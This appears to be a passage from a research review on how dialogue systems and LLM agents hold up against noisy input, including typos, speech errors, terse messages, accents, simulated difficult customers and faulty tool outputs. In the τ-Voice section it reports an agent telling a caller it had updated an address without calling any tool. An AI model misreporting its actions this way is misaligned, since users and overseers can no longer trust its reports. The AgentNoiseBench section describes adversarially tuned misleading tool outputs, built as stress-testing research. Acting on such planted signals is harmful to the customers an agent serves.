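Bordes and colleagues report an average of 18 system responses per Task 5 conversation, and Wu and colleagues count 18.4. At BossNet's accuracy of 97.8% per response, $0.978^{18}$, or about 67%, of conversations should have no errors, and the observed figure is 67.2%. The altered conversations contain more system replies, but only the original responses count, so 18 still applies.

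| Test | System | Per-response accuracy (%) | Predicted per-dialogue accuracy (%) | Observed per-dialogue accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | BossNet | 97.8 | 67 | 67.2 |
| Original | GLMP | 99.2 | 87 | 88.5 |
| Altered | BossNet | 90.4 | 16 | 37.9 |
| Altered | GLMP | 87.2 | 9 | 12.7 |
| New names | BossNet | 90.8 | 17 | 12.1 |
| New names | GLMP | 92.3 | 24 | 21.8 |

The prediction works well for the original conversations but is far too low for BossNet on the altered ones. There, BossNet got 90.4% of responses right, making about 1.7 errors per conversation. If these errors had been scattered at random, only 16% of conversations would have had none. But 38% had none, so the errors were concentrated in the other 62%, which averaged nearly three each.

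Some of the gap arises because conversations vary in length and short ones are easier to complete without an error. If the number of responses typically differed from the average by four, the predictions would rise to about 18% for BossNet and 10% for GLMP. That increase would explain a good part of GLMP's gap but very little of BossNet's.

One would expect inserted turns to cause clustered errors, because an added exchange stays in the history until the conversation ends. If it confuses the system once, it can do so again at every later response. The task may also contribute. Wu and colleagues found that GLMP's mistakes on the bAbI tasks came mainly from recommending restaurants, where it sometimes kept offering places the user had already rejected. The simulated user accepts each suggestion with a probability of 25%, so some conversations contain one suggestion and others many, and a system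 that has trouble with this step can fail repeatedly in the longer ones.

New names spread errors over more conversations than the alterations do. BossNet's per-response accuracy was almost the same on the original conversations with new names (90.8%) as on the altered conversations with familiar names (90.4%), but it completed only 12% of the conversations with new names without an error, compared with 38% of the altered ones. Nearly every conversation with new names probably contains one or two responses in which the system has to repeat such a name, which would explain the difference.

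### The replies that nobody scored

Ganhotra and colleagues wrote both the user's and the system's turns in each added exchange, and they scored only the responses that were already in the original conversations. When a driver asks what the assistant can do, for example, GLMP receives the question with the answer already written, and the test measures only its later responses about petrol stations or appointments.

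A system that cannot describe itself could therefore get a perfect score. The test may also exaggerate the damage from the user's question, because much of the added text, including the description of the assistant's services, belongs to the system's side. GLMP was trained on conversations without such descriptions and would probably have given a short, irrelevant reply. That reply might have harmed later responses less, since it would have added fewer names to the memory, or more, if it had provoked a complaint or a repeated question. The largest fall in the experiment thus measures how GLMP handles a reply it did not generate, rather than how it handles a driver's question about the assistant.

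There is also no evidence that the amount of added material is realistic. How often a pattern occurs depends on where the rules could insert it, not on how often drivers talk that way. Half of the in-car conversations received ten extra utterances, which made them about three times as long. Ganhotra and colleagues conclude that these turns will make a deployed system perform worse than expected. Their results support that, but the actual loss could be very different from 62% or 85%.

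Ganhotra, Moore and colleagues released the altered test sets as *naturalistic variation goal oriented dialog datasets* (2020). They left the training conversations unchanged, so unlike the bAbI+ experiments, theirs did not test whether better training data would help.

### Later tests that include the reply

Stricker and Paroubek (2024), in *Chitchat as Interference*, used a large language model, Llama-2-70B, to add a personal backstory to one user request in each of several thousand MultiWOZ conversations. In one, a user who needs a taxi to a birthday party adds that they are nervous because their crush invited them. They scored the system's reply to the backstory as well as its progress with the task.

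Stricker and Paroubek then trained a smaller model, Llama-2-7B, on the ordinary conversations. It gave users the details they had asked for in 72.85% of conversations, with or without the backstories. However, it usually ignored the backstory and only confirmed the taxi. Stricker and Paroubek attribute this consistency to the pretrained model and to a training method that leaves most of its weights unchanged. A backstory disrupts a conversation less than ten extra utterances do, so this result does not show that the model would have passed the test with capability questions.

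A second version, trained on conversations that began with separate chit-chat, succeeded in only 51% of conversations with backstories. It had learned to treat each turn as either chit-chat or a request, so it wished the nervous user a great time and ignored the request for a taxi. A third version, trained on conversations with backstories, handled both parts and succeeded in 73% of conversations. Human judges ranked its replies first in 92% of ratings. Training on natural conversation can therefore do harm if the training data combines chit-chat and requests differently from the way real users do.

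Besides users who request unavailable services, Shim and colleagues simulated users who stray into side topics, such as which sights to visit first, and complain if the agent ignores them. A bad reply can therefore make the rest of the conversation harder for the agent. When users strayed in this way, the success rates of five language models fell by an average of 29.1% in relative terms, or about 11 percentage points. On booking tasks, GPT-4.1-mini's success rate fell only from 92.7% to 89.3%, while the weaker GPT-4.1-nano's fell from 23.6% to 9.8%. GPT-4.1-nano drew the most complaints, and many of its conversations reached the 30-step limit before it finished the task.

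*NC-Bench*, whose first author also worked on the 2020 experiment, tests the part of the Natural Conversation Framework that the earlier work left out. A language model reads a short conversation that ends with one of these turns and writes the next line. A second language model classifies the kind of action that line performs. The test covers Claude Haiku 4.5 and six open models with two to eight billion parameters, so larger models may well do better.

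The models passed on nearly all ordinary questions, but the test accepts any suitable type of reply, including an admission that the model doesn't know. They did worst when the user asked them to repeat something, passing only 21% of the time. In most of these failures they reworded their previous answer instead of repeating it, which many users would not mind. Their other failures are harder to excuse. When the user closed a topic with "got it" or "thanks", a quarter of the replies failed, mostly because the model kept explaining. When a model was collecting details for a request and the user corrected it, it often asked for details it already had. Haiku 4.5 handled 70% of these corrections properly, and the weakest model only 35%.

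## Misspellings, speech errors and terse messages in intent recognition

The restaurant systems chose each reply directly from the conversation. In many deployed chatbots, however, a separate component first turns the user's message into a structured request, and the rest of the system acts on that request. A typing error or a misheard word can therefore cause a failure before the system starts to choose a reply.

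### Intents and slots

The component classifies the intent of a message by picking the kind of request, such as finding a flight or asking about a fare, from a fixed list. It also does slot labelling, which finds the words that supply the details, usually by labelling every word as B (the start of a value), I (its continuation) or O (outside any value).

| Word | book | a | flight | from | San | Jose | to | NYC |
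|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | O | O | O | O | B-origin | I-origin | O | B-destination |

Around 2020, the best systems did both jobs with BERT, a language model trained on books and Wikipedia. BERT splits a message into words and word fragments and gives each one a vector $h_i$ that depends on the text around it. It also produces a vector $h_0$ for the whole message. Two small added layers turn these vectors into predictions:

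$$P(\text{intent}) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh_0 + b) \qquad P(\text{label}_i) = \mathrm{softmax}(Vh_i + c)$$

Such models scored above 95% on the two standard tests, ATIS (questions about air travel) and Snips (commands to a voice assistant), both of which consist of clean data.

### Six kinds of written noise

For *On the Robustness of Goal Oriented Dialogue Systems to Real-World Noise* (2021), Krone, Sengupta and Mansour made noisy versions of both tests. Trained annotators introduced abbreviations, synonyms, paraphrases and different word forms, but left the slot values unchanged. One program put messages in capitals, and another replaced 15% of words with real misspellings from a public collection.

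| Noise | Example | Intents, ATIS | Intents, Snips | Slots, ATIS | Slots, Snips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | BOOK A FLIGHT | 25.7 | 75.7 | 79.4 | 91.3 |
| Synonyms | reserve a flight | 39.3 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| Abbreviations | a flight 2 nyc | 9.5 | 1.0 | 16.0 | 10.6 |
| Paraphrases | can you book me a flight | 6.2 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Misspellings | buk a flight | 1.5 | 0.3 | 8.6 | 5.1 |
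| Changed word forms | start booking a flight | 0.9 | 1.1 | −1.2 | 10.6 |

*Points lost by BERT after training on clean messages (accuracy for intents, F1 for slots)*

The average loss was 13.5 points for intents and 18.9 for slots, mostly because of capitals. Without them, the averages fall to 6.1 and 5.6 points. The version of BERT in this experiment is case-sensitive and has few fully capitalised words in its vocabulary, so it breaks "WOULD" into W, O, U and LD. A developer could probably avoid much of this loss by converting fully capitalised messages to lower case first.

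The errors on synonyms are more worrying because the messages contain no mistakes. On ATIS, BERT had learned to connect single words with intents, such as "flight" with a request for flights and "plane" with a question about aircraft types. When a user said "plane" and meant "flight", it chose the wrong intent. Krone and colleagues suspect this happened because the ATIS training messages are too uniform. Outside the slot values, ATIS has only 430 different words, compared with 842 in Snips, where synonyms did almost no harm.

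Training BERT on messages with artificial noise raised scores on the noisy tests by an average of 11.5 points for intents and 17.3 for slots, with little effect on the clean tests. Capitals again inflate the averages. Without them, the gains are 3.8 and 4.4 points, which is still well over half of the loss from the other noise.

These gains are better evidence than the corresponding results on bAbI+, where one program made the noise for both training and testing. Here only the capitals came from the same rule in both. The artificial misspellings in the training data, for example, imitated typing slips, while the test contained people's real errors. Overlap between the training and test noise still mattered. The artificial abbreviations included 74% of those in the Snips test, and intent accuracy there recovered completely. On ATIS they included only 40%, and accuracy rose 2.4 points, to 88.9%.

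Krone and colleagues also tried adding misspellings to the general text used to pre-train BERT. This raised slot F1 on misspelled Snips messages from 91.2 to 91.9, whereas training on noisy task messages gave 95.3. The additional pre-training lasted only 9,500 steps, so the result is weak evidence about current language models, which were trained on far more misspelled text.

### Speech errors and other changes in LAUG

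*Robustness Testing of Language Understanding in Task-Oriented Dialog* (Liu, Takanobu and colleagues, 2020) extended this kind of test to speech. Its toolkit, LAUG, changes messages in four ways. It inserts, deletes, swaps or replaces words, paraphrases whole messages with a language model, imitates speech errors, and adds disfluencies. To imitate speech errors, a synthetic voice reads the message aloud and a speech recogniser transcribes it, which can turn "Leicester" into "lester" and "for 3 people" into "free people".

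Liu and colleagues applied LAUG to MultiWOZ, where the models had to find the intents and slot values in a user's message and could also read the two turns before it. For noisy training, they doubled the training set by adding an altered copy of each message.

| Test messages | BERT, clean training | BERT, clean and noisy training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.4 | 93.3 |
| Word changes | 91.0 | 92.2 |
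| Paraphrases | 88.5 | 89.5 |
| Speech recognition errors | 82.4 | 89.9 |
| Disfluencies | 86.0 | 92.7 |
| Average of the four | 87.0 | 91.1 |
| Recordings of real people | 65.2 | 69.1 |

*F1 (%)*

Speech recognition errors did the most damage, followed by disfluencies. Self-corrections were the harmful kind of disfluency, as in the restaurant dialogues. When Liu and colleagues removed them from the test, BERT regained 5.1 of the 7.4 points it had lost.

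Training on one kind of noise hardly helped with another. When the training messages included every kind of noise except disfluencies, BERT scored 85.2% on disfluent messages, slightly worse than after clean training. Leaving speech errors out of the training messages lowered its score on messages with speech errors from 89.9% to 83.5%. Training on misspellings is therefore unlikely to improve results on speech.

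The last row of the table shows results for 240 requests that people spoke in their own words and a speech recogniser transcribed. BERT's F1 was 28 points lower than on the original messages, and noisy training recovered only four of those points, or about a seventh, compared with nearly two thirds on the artificial noise. One reason is that a real message can combine several problems. Another is that people phrase things in ways the toolkit did not produce. Liu and colleagues found unfamiliar wording in 21 of 48 errors before noisy training and in 20 of 44 after it.

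### How people write to a chatbot

Both of those studies corrupted existing messages, whereas Zhang and Yu (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, examined a shift that comes from the users. Companies often build customer service chatbots from old transcripts in which customers wrote to human agents. Customers may write differently to a chatbot, so the transcripts may not match the messages it receives.

Zhang and Yu of Amazon compared real messages sent to chatbots with real messages sent to human agents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated each message from 1 to 5 on six qualities. Messages to human agents scored 14.5% higher for politeness, 5.3% higher for grammar and 1.4% higher for variety of vocabulary. The two groups did not differ significantly in how informative, clear or emotional they were. People seem to give chatbots the same information but take less care over how they write it.

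These are records of ordinary service chats, so customers who reached a chatbot may also have had different problems from those who reached a person. But Zhang and Yu cite earlier work by Gnewuch and colleagues, in which users of a service that mixed chatbots with human staff wrote longer messages and more complex sentences when they knew a human was involved. This supports the view that people write differently depending on whether they think they are addressing a chatbot or a person.

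Zhang and Yu then tested whether the shift matters for intent recognition. They took 13,000 opening messages from chats with human agents and had Claude write a terse and a formal version of each. In their example, a polite request for help with flights and hotels for a trip to Paris next month becomes "paris next month. flights hotels?" in the terse version, while the formal one begins with "Good afternoon!" and ends with thanks. They trained Mistral-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, separately on the original messages, the terse rewrites, the formal rewrites, and all three together, and tested each resulting model on 1,357 real messages to chatbots.

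| Messages | Grammar | Politeness | Vocabulary | Intent accuracy after training on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, to human agents | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Terse rewrites | −15.8 | −18.7 | −12.8 | −2.6 |
| Formal rewrites | +56.9 | +67.5 | +47.7 | −1.8 |
| All three together | +35.3 | +44.5 | +31.1 | +2.9 |
| Real messages to chatbots | about −5 | about −13 | about −1 | – |

*Relative difference from the original messages (%); the last row follows from the ratings above*

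The combined set did best. The terse set gave the lowest accuracy, even though it was meant to imitate how people write to chatbots. Zhang and Yu attribute this to the set's narrow range, arguing that a model trained on only one style performs poorly with real users, who write in many.

Another possible reason, based on the ratings, is that the terse rewrites did not match how real users write to chatbots. Real users were about 5% less grammatical with a chatbot, while the rewrites were 16% less grammatical. The rewrites' vocabulary was 13% poorer, although that of real users had hardly changed. The rewrites were closer than the originals to real chatbot messages only in politeness. Claude was supposed to lower each rating by one point, but in the Paris example all three ratings drop from 3 to 1.

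Style can't be the whole explanation, because the formal rewrites were much further from the real messages than the terse ones and still did slightly better. Claude wrote most or all of the text in both sets, and it may have dropped or blurred details that distinguish one intent from another, even though it was told to preserve the meaning. The combined set still contained every original message.

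The same problem may have affected Zhang and Yu's other remedy. They used the model trained on the original messages and, at run time, had Claude rewrite any user message that scored 2 or less for grammar, politeness or vocabulary. Claude rewrote each one to match the ratings of a randomly chosen message to a human agent. Accuracy fell by 1.9%. Zhang and Yu suspect that the rewriting obscured cues to the user's intent.

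Some of the 2.9% gain could come from more training, because the combined set was three times as large as the others. Zhang and Yu did not test this by training a model on a mixed set of 13,000 messages, or on the originals for three times as long. The make-up of the combined set is also unclear. If it held equal numbers of all three kinds of message, its grammar rating should be about 14% above that of the originals, but the published rating is 35% above. Either formal rewrites made up well over half of the set or the published ratings contain an error.

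The effects are small. Because the data is private, Zhang and Yu publish only relative changes, not each model's accuracy. If the first model got 80% of intents right, a gain of 2.9% would mean about 31 more correct answers out of 1,357. This is the only gain they mark as statistically significant. The experiment covers one fairly small model and one company's customers. Claude also rated its own rewrites, and Zhang and Yu report no check of its ratings by people. The finding that people write more bluntly to chatbots seems fairly solid, but the advice to train on mixed styles needs a test that holds the amount of data constant.

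### Spoken assistants

A voice assistant has to handle the sound of a message as well as its wording. The most informative test of this so far is *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), which turns 278 customer service tasks from the text-based τ-bench family into phone calls. The tasks, tools and scoring stay the same, so speech and text results can be compared directly.

A language model writes the caller's lines and a synthetic voice speaks them. In the clean condition, callers have American accents, speak from a quiet room and are polite. The realistic condition adds other accents, street noise, missing bits of audio, and callers who cough, interrupt, murmur "mm-hmm" or say "hold on" to someone else. GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks in text. Voice agents from Google, OpenAI and xAI completed between 31% and 51% with clean audio and between 26% and 38% in the realistic condition.

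For the 114 retail tasks, Ray and colleagues also added each difficulty separately.

| Condition | Google | OpenAI | xAI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 45 | 71 | 48 | 55 |
| With noise | 40 | 67 | 46 | 51 |
| With accents | 44 | 60 | 30 | 44 |
| With interruptions and other turn-taking | 33 | 57 | 52 | 47 |
| All three | 30 | 45 | 39 | 38 |

*Retail tasks completed (%)*

Accents lowered scores the most on average, but mainly for xAI's agent, which lost 18 points, while Google's lost one. Google's agent lost the most points from interruptions. With 114 tasks, four points is only about five tasks, so xAI's apparent improvement with interruptions is probably due to chance.

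Two raters reviewed 91 failed calls, from tasks that language models could do in text or that most voice agents could do with clean audio. The most common obstacle was verifying the caller's identity. The agents misheard names and email addresses even when callers spelled them out, and without a correct name they could not open the account. Reasoning errors were at least as common as transcription errors, and one agent told a caller it had updated an address when it had not called any tool.

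The agents also had to recognise sounds that need no answer. OpenAI's agent ignored only 6% of coughs, murmurs and remarks to other people. A caller may also interrupt with a correction, such as "Actually, it was my work address, not home." *IHBench* (2026) tests whether an agent can take in the correction and resume at the right step without repeating what the caller has already heard.

Voice agents have improved quickly since then. Sierra's *𝜏-voice*, an update from the company behind the benchmark, reports that the best score rose from 30% for a model of August 2025 to 67% for one of April 2026, after xAI added explicit reasoning to its voice model. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* now lists Phonic 1.1 at 83%, Gemini 4 Live at 75% and Grok Voice 3.0 at 72% on a revised version of the test. These scores are not comparable with the older ones, according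 to Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*. The revised test uses only two caller voices, so high scores on it are weak evidence that accents no longer affect performance.

The size of the accent effect was uncertain from the start. Ray and colleagues used synthetic voices and call their accent results indicative rather than definitive. Their accented callers also differed in personality. In Artificial Analysis's adaptation of these callers, the man with a Bengali accent sounds far away and distracted, and the man with a French accent is hurried and annoyed.

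In *EVA-Bench*, Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by varying accent and noise independently of personality. They tested 12 systems on calls to airlines and company help desks. A French accent caused no significant loss of accuracy in any of the three models that process speech directly, including GPT-Realtime-1.5, the OpenAI model that had lost 11 points with the accented callers in τ-Voice. The difference may come from the callers' personalities or from the choice of accents.

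Accents and noise affected pipelines with a separate speech recogniser much more. When a French accent was combined with coffee-shop noise, the average task completion rate fell by 19 percentage points for the seven pipelines, while the average for the three direct models stayed within five points of its level on clean audio. The language model in a pipeline cannot recover a word that the recogniser has lost, as with "Milan" in the test by Lin and colleagues.

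Names, dates and codes are the words that matter most. Across the seven pipelines, the share of these that the recogniser transcribed correctly was closely correlated with the share of tasks completed ($r = 0.93$). Pipelines that got fewer than 70% of them right completed 37% of tasks, against 60% for the rest. Seven systems are too few to separate the recogniser's contribution from that of the language model behind it, but the connection is plausible because a confirmation code with one wrong character will not find the booking, even though it counts as nearly perfect under word error rate, the usual measure of speech recognition.

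## Language model agents tested with noisy users and tools

Besides the customer's words, an LLM agent relies on a written policy, the earlier conversation and whatever its tools return. A fault in any of these can lead it to change the wrong booking. In 2026, two groups deliberately added such faults, much as the bAbI+ team had added hesitations to restaurant requests. The first group built on a customer service test in which a program can check the result.

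### Fixing a customer's phone

In τ-bench, the simulated customer can only talk. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) extended the test in *τ²-bench* with a telecom help desk where the customer has to do some of the troubleshooting. If mobile data stops working, for example, the agent can look up the account and enable roaming, but only the customer can read the phone's status bar or switch off airplane mode. The simulated customer therefore has 30 tools for reading or changing the settings of a mock phone.

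Each telecom task combines small faults. Each fault has one function that creates it (for example, by switching on airplane mode), another that repairs it, and a third that checks the final state, such as whether the phone has a connection. A program combined these faults into 2,285 tasks and confirmed that each task stays unsolved until every repair is complete. The test uses 114 of these tasks, along with 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. The agent must also follow a policy, as in τ-bench.

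Success in the telecom tasks depends only on the final state, so researchers can change what the customer says without changing what counts as the right outcome.

Even without added noise, GPT-4.1 completed 34% of the telecom tasks when it had to work through a simulated customer, 18 percentage points less than when it controlled the phone itself. Agents generally did better with a patient office administrator as the customer than with a retired librarian who gets flustered by technical terms. When the customer had no specified personality, agents did about as badly as with the librarian, or worse.

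### Ten kinds of noise

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentNoiseBench*, added noise to τ²-bench and VitaBench, two tests of agents that talk with users and call tools. They sorted common problems from real conversations between users and agents into five kinds of user noise and five kinds of tool noise. In their illustration, a customer asks how many suitcases a flight reservation allows, and the correct answer is one.

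| Source | Noise | What changes in the example |
|---|---|---|
| User | Ambiguity | The customer no longer mentions the reservation |
| User | Contradiction | The customer thinks the answer is "either one or three" |
| User | Redundancy | The customer asks the same question twice |
| User | Topic drift | The customer also asks about meals and aisle seats |
| User | Boundary probing | The customer asks about taking an extra suitcase without paying |
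| Tool | Execution failure | The lookup returns an error |
| Tool | Incomplete response | The cabin class is missing |
| Tool | Wrong output | The record shows first class and three suitcases |
| Tool | Misleading signal | A note adds that passengers can often bring extra bags |
| Tool | Redundancy | The record contains time stamps and log numbers |

The user noise in these examples is mild. The "contradictory" customer is only unsure and asks the agent to confirm the number. The wrong tool output is much harsher, because no agent could detect the error unless a second lookup returned the true record.

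A language model $G$ rewrites each message or tool result $x$ according to a prompt $\theta$. Wang and colleagues kept revising this prompt to find the version that did the most damage to a reference agent, OpenAI's o3, while leaving the task solvable:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta}\ L\big(A_{\text{ref}},\,G(x;\theta)\big)\quad\text{subject to the task remaining solvable}$$

Here $L$ measures the drop in the reference agent $A_{\text{ref}}$'s performance. They then used the same prompt for every model, assuming that noise that disrupts a strong agent will also disrupt others. This treats all models alike, but it makes the test a search for weaknesses rather than an estimate of what ordinary customers do.

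### More damage from tools than from users

| Model | τ²-bench, clean | User noise | Tool noise | VitaBench, clean | User noise | Tool noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max, with reasoning | 87 | 78 | 56 | 47 | 40 | 34 |
| GPT-5.2 | 81 | 72 | 61 | 53 | 45 | 45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 73 | 65 | 57 | 51 | 41 | 41 |
| o3 | 70 | 68 | 57 | 50 | 44 | 46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 56 | 50 | 30 | 41 | 33 | 31 |
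| DeepSeek-V3 | 47 | 37 | 31 | 25 | 20 | 17 |

*Tasks completed (%), averaged over four attempts*

Across all 25 model set-ups in the main results, average success on τ²-bench fell from 64% to 56% with user noise and to 42% with tool noise. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model can often repair an unclear request from general knowledge but cannot guess the contents of a record it has never read. This explanation is plausible, but the difference between the two kinds of noise almost disappears on VitaBench, where average success fell from 41% to 33% with user noise and to 32% with tool noise. The researchers also raise the possibility that simulated users are hard to control and may not deliver the noise reliably.

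The noise was tuned to hurt o3 in particular, yet no other model lost a smaller share of its τ²-bench score to user noise. The fall in o3's score, from 70% to 68%, amounts to roughly six of 280 runs and could be chance, because Wang and colleagues used only a quarter of the tasks, or about 70. On VitaBench, o3 lost six points. The tuning apparently produced little noise that reliably confuses o3 in customer service conversations, and noise tuned against another model might have produced a different ranking.

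Wang and colleagues' main results give little support to their conclusion that models which reason at length before acting are often less robust. They attribute this to the models treating noise as a meaningful clue and building an argument around it. They tested seven models both with and without reasoning. On τ²-bench, the average relative loss from user noise was 11% either way, and the loss from tool noise was 33% with reasoning and 37% without.

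The timing of the noise had a more consistent effect. For most models, noise in the middle of a task did more harm than noise near the beginning or end. Wang and colleagues suggest that the agent is still uncertain early on and may act more cautiously, and that by the end it has few decisions left, but they did not test this explanation separately.

Their results for individual kinds of noise need more caution. They describe contradiction as the most harmful kind of user noise and ambiguity as fairly mild, but on the retail tasks ambiguity harmed all 17 model set-ups more than contradiction did. The airline figures have a worse problem, because for all 16 set-ups the score with boundary probing is identical to the clean score, and the score with misleading tool signals is within 0.1 points of the score with ambiguous customers. Separate runs would hardly ever match this closely, so some columns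 are probably copies of others. If the averages above use these columns, they contain the same errors.

The evidence that execution failures hurt performance is more convincing. On retail tasks, GPT-5.2's score dropped from 73% to 35% when tools failed, but only to 67% when they returned superfluous details.

### Checking the path as well as the result

An agent whose lookup fails could guess that the customer may bring one suitcase. The answer would be right, but only by luck. Wang and colleagues therefore define a stricter score for a run with steps $s_1,\dots,s_T$:

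$$\text{score} = \mathbb{I}_{\text{task}}(s_T)\times\prod_{i=1}^{T}\mathbb{I}_{\text{step}}(s_i)$$

The first term is 1 if the final result is correct and 0 otherwise. Each of the other terms is 1 if its step is valid and consistent with the task, and 0 otherwise. One bad step therefore makes the whole score 0, even if the agent reaches the correct result by a lucky guess.

This score also penalises agents that correct their own mistakes. If an agent believes the misleading note about extra bags, then checks the policy and corrects itself before answering, it still scores 0 because of the earlier step, even though a developer would welcome the correction. Wang and colleagues do not report this score separately from ordinary success, so readers cannot tell how many of the successes were lucky.

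### Plainly off-topic requests

Questions like the one about frost now seem to cause little trouble. In *DarwinTOD*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a booking system that runs on GPT-5.1 and revises its written strategies after each conversation. They mixed three kinds of disruptive message into ordinary simulated dialogues, with 30 dialogues for each kind, and people rated the replies from 0 to 5.

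| Message | Example | Keeps to the task | Declines or redirects well | Sounds natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical | "I want to travel to space" | 4.82 | 4.45 | 4.33 |
| Out of domain | "What is the weather today?" | 4.75 | 4.62 | 4.40 |
| Impolite | "You are so slow, hurry up!" | 4.88 | 4.70 | 4.28 |

The system has separate components, each a prompted language model. The first extracts details such as a city or a date from the message. A question about today's weather contains no booking details, so this component leaves its record of the request unchanged. The second component identifies what is still missing and chooses to ask for it, and the third writes the question. The system therefore returns to the booking after a message it cannot use.

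That is a big change from the 2018 restaurant system, which got every foreign request wrong after training on clean dialogues. But the two tests measure different things. The older system had to pick the exact fallback action, while people judged these replies by impression. Zhang and colleagues also do not report how many bookings succeeded with and without the interruptions.

The stress test's examples are easy for this design because they contain nothing that looks like a booking detail. A harder example would be "Will it rain in the centre on Friday?", which mentions an area and a day that the first component might record as part of the request. The stress test cannot show whether the system would avoid this mistake.

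### Customers who do not cooperate

Off-topic remarks can do more harm when they accompany a real request. Of the four user behaviours that Shim and colleagues simulated, straying into side topics did the most harm. Averaging their published results for five models on two benchmarks gives relative losses of about 18% for incomplete messages, 12% for requests for unavailable services, and 11% for impatience.

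Some incomplete messages were very short, such as "Book train, 2", and others were sent too early, such as "I want to res". The simulator tracked what the customer had left out and supplied it later, so the agent eventually had everything it needed. The average loss was 24% on bookings based on MultiWOZ and 11% on τ-bench. In the MultiWOZ version, agents had to look up how their tools worked, and they invented tool parameters more often when messages were incomplete. In τ-bench, the prompt already contained the full instructions, and agents hardly ever made this error.

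Impatient customers got angry when the agent reported a failure or took too long, and all five models responded by apologizing much more often. Each apology used up one of the 30 steps allowed for a task and delayed the result the customer was waiting for. Shim and colleagues also left out eight τ-bench tasks in which the correct action is to transfer the customer to a human. Agents transferred difficult customers far too readily, and an agent that transferred all of them would have scored well on those tasks.

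GPT-4.1-mini coped well with each behaviour alone but less well with two at once. On MultiWOZ bookings, side topics alone lowered its success rate by 3.4 points and incomplete messages alone by 4.5, but together they lowered it by 16.6, to 76.1%. The combined loss exceeded the sum of the separate losses for five of the six pairs tested. Testing one kind of noise at a time may therefore underestimate the effect of users who send incomplete messages and also raise side topics. In the in-car experiment with GLMP, by contrast, several unusual patterns together did slightly less harm than their separate effects would suggest.

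Simulated customers are less challenging when a language model is only instructed to be difficult. With such a simulator, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded with 87.6% of customers who combined side topics and incomplete messages. The success rate was 76.1% when Shim and colleagues added separate modules that insert the behaviour and check whether the agent has responded to it. Human judges preferred the modular simulator in about 70% of comparisons, so the added difficulty does not seem to come from unnatural behaviour.

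### How far to trust a simulated customer

*ChatChecker* (2025) gives two reasons why most simulators are cooperative. Developers base them on examples from existing dialogues, and they instruct the language model to try to complete a task that the system supports. Zhou and colleagues compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 τ-bench tasks, with the same agent. The simulators gave more information at the start than people did and objected less often when something went wrong. They also tended to rate the agent more favourably. A high score with a simulator is therefore weak evidence that an agent will do well with people.

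Simulators can also make outright mistakes. Barres and colleagues sampled conversations in which GPT-4.1 played the customer and had two annotators check each one.

| Domain | Conversations with any simulator error (%) | With an error that prevented success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 47 | 13 |
| Retail | 40 | 12 |
| Telecom | 16 | 6 |

They attribute the lower rates in telecom to the mock phone. A simulated customer who is asked about the status bar can read it with a tool instead of having to invent an answer.

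Simulator errors are large compared with some effects of added noise. They made success impossible in 12% to 13% of the airline and retail conversations that the annotators checked, while user noise lowered GPT-5.2's score on τ²-bench by nine points. The clean and noisy tests would both contain simulator errors, so these errors may not explain the nine-point drop, but they make small differences between models harder to interpret.

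Some errors help the agent. In an example from *UserProxyBench* (2026), a simulated customer gives a phone number before the agent has asked for it. The agent then succeeds without doing what the task was meant to test, and the ordinary success score does not show this. *UserProxyBench* therefore scores the simulated customer separately on whether it follows its instructions. This score does not measure whether real customers behave as the instructions describe.

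The choice of simulator can also affect comparisons between groups of users and between easy and hard tasks. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports demographic biases and scores miscalibrated across difficulty levels. Its experiments used only GPT-4o as the agent and only one benchmark, so the size of these problems for newer agents is unknown.

### Changing one input at a time

*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on longer tasks from APEX-Agents, which covers investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and Toolathlon, whose tasks span several software applications. The experiment changed one of four inputs: the user's request, the written procedures, information carried over from earlier, or the descriptions of the tools. Each change removed something necessary, added something irrelevant, or replaced something correct with something false. Each model attempted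 every task once under each of the 12 combinations of input and change.

If the change removes necessary information, the agent can get it by asking a simulated user. A second language model checked that each altered task was still solvable.

| Model | APEX-Agents, clean | Altered | Relative loss (%) | Toolathlon, clean | Altered | Relative loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 5.7 | 34.0 | 29.7 | 12.6 |
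| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 68.2 | 15.8 | 32.0 | 28.3 | 11.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 80.3 | 4.4 | 32.0 | 24.1 | 24.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 46.6 | 28.0 | 21.4 | 23.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 2.5 | 32.0 | 23.0 | 28.1 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 | 36.4 | 43.1 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 40.8 |
| Average of all ten models | 70.3 | 55.0 | 21.8 | 25.0 | 18.4 | 26.4 |

*Scores out of 100. APEX-Agents gives partial credit, and Toolathlon does not.*

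DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the best clean score on APEX-Agents but lost nearly half of it with noisy users and tools, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored four points lower on the clean test and lost almost nothing. Neither the clean scores nor a general index of model capability, on which the two are only one point apart, would have predicted this difference. Across ten models, the more capable ones tended to lose less, but the relationship was weak and not statistically significant.

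One reason is that a clean test gives the agent correct and complete information, so it can do very well without ever checking a figure against its source or asking a question. Another is that different problems did the most damage on each benchmark. On APEX-Agents, these were false, missing or superfluous procedures. On Toolathlon, information missing from the user's request did far more damage than any other combination. Kimi K3 was the most robust of the ten models on APEX-Agents but only average on Toolathlon.

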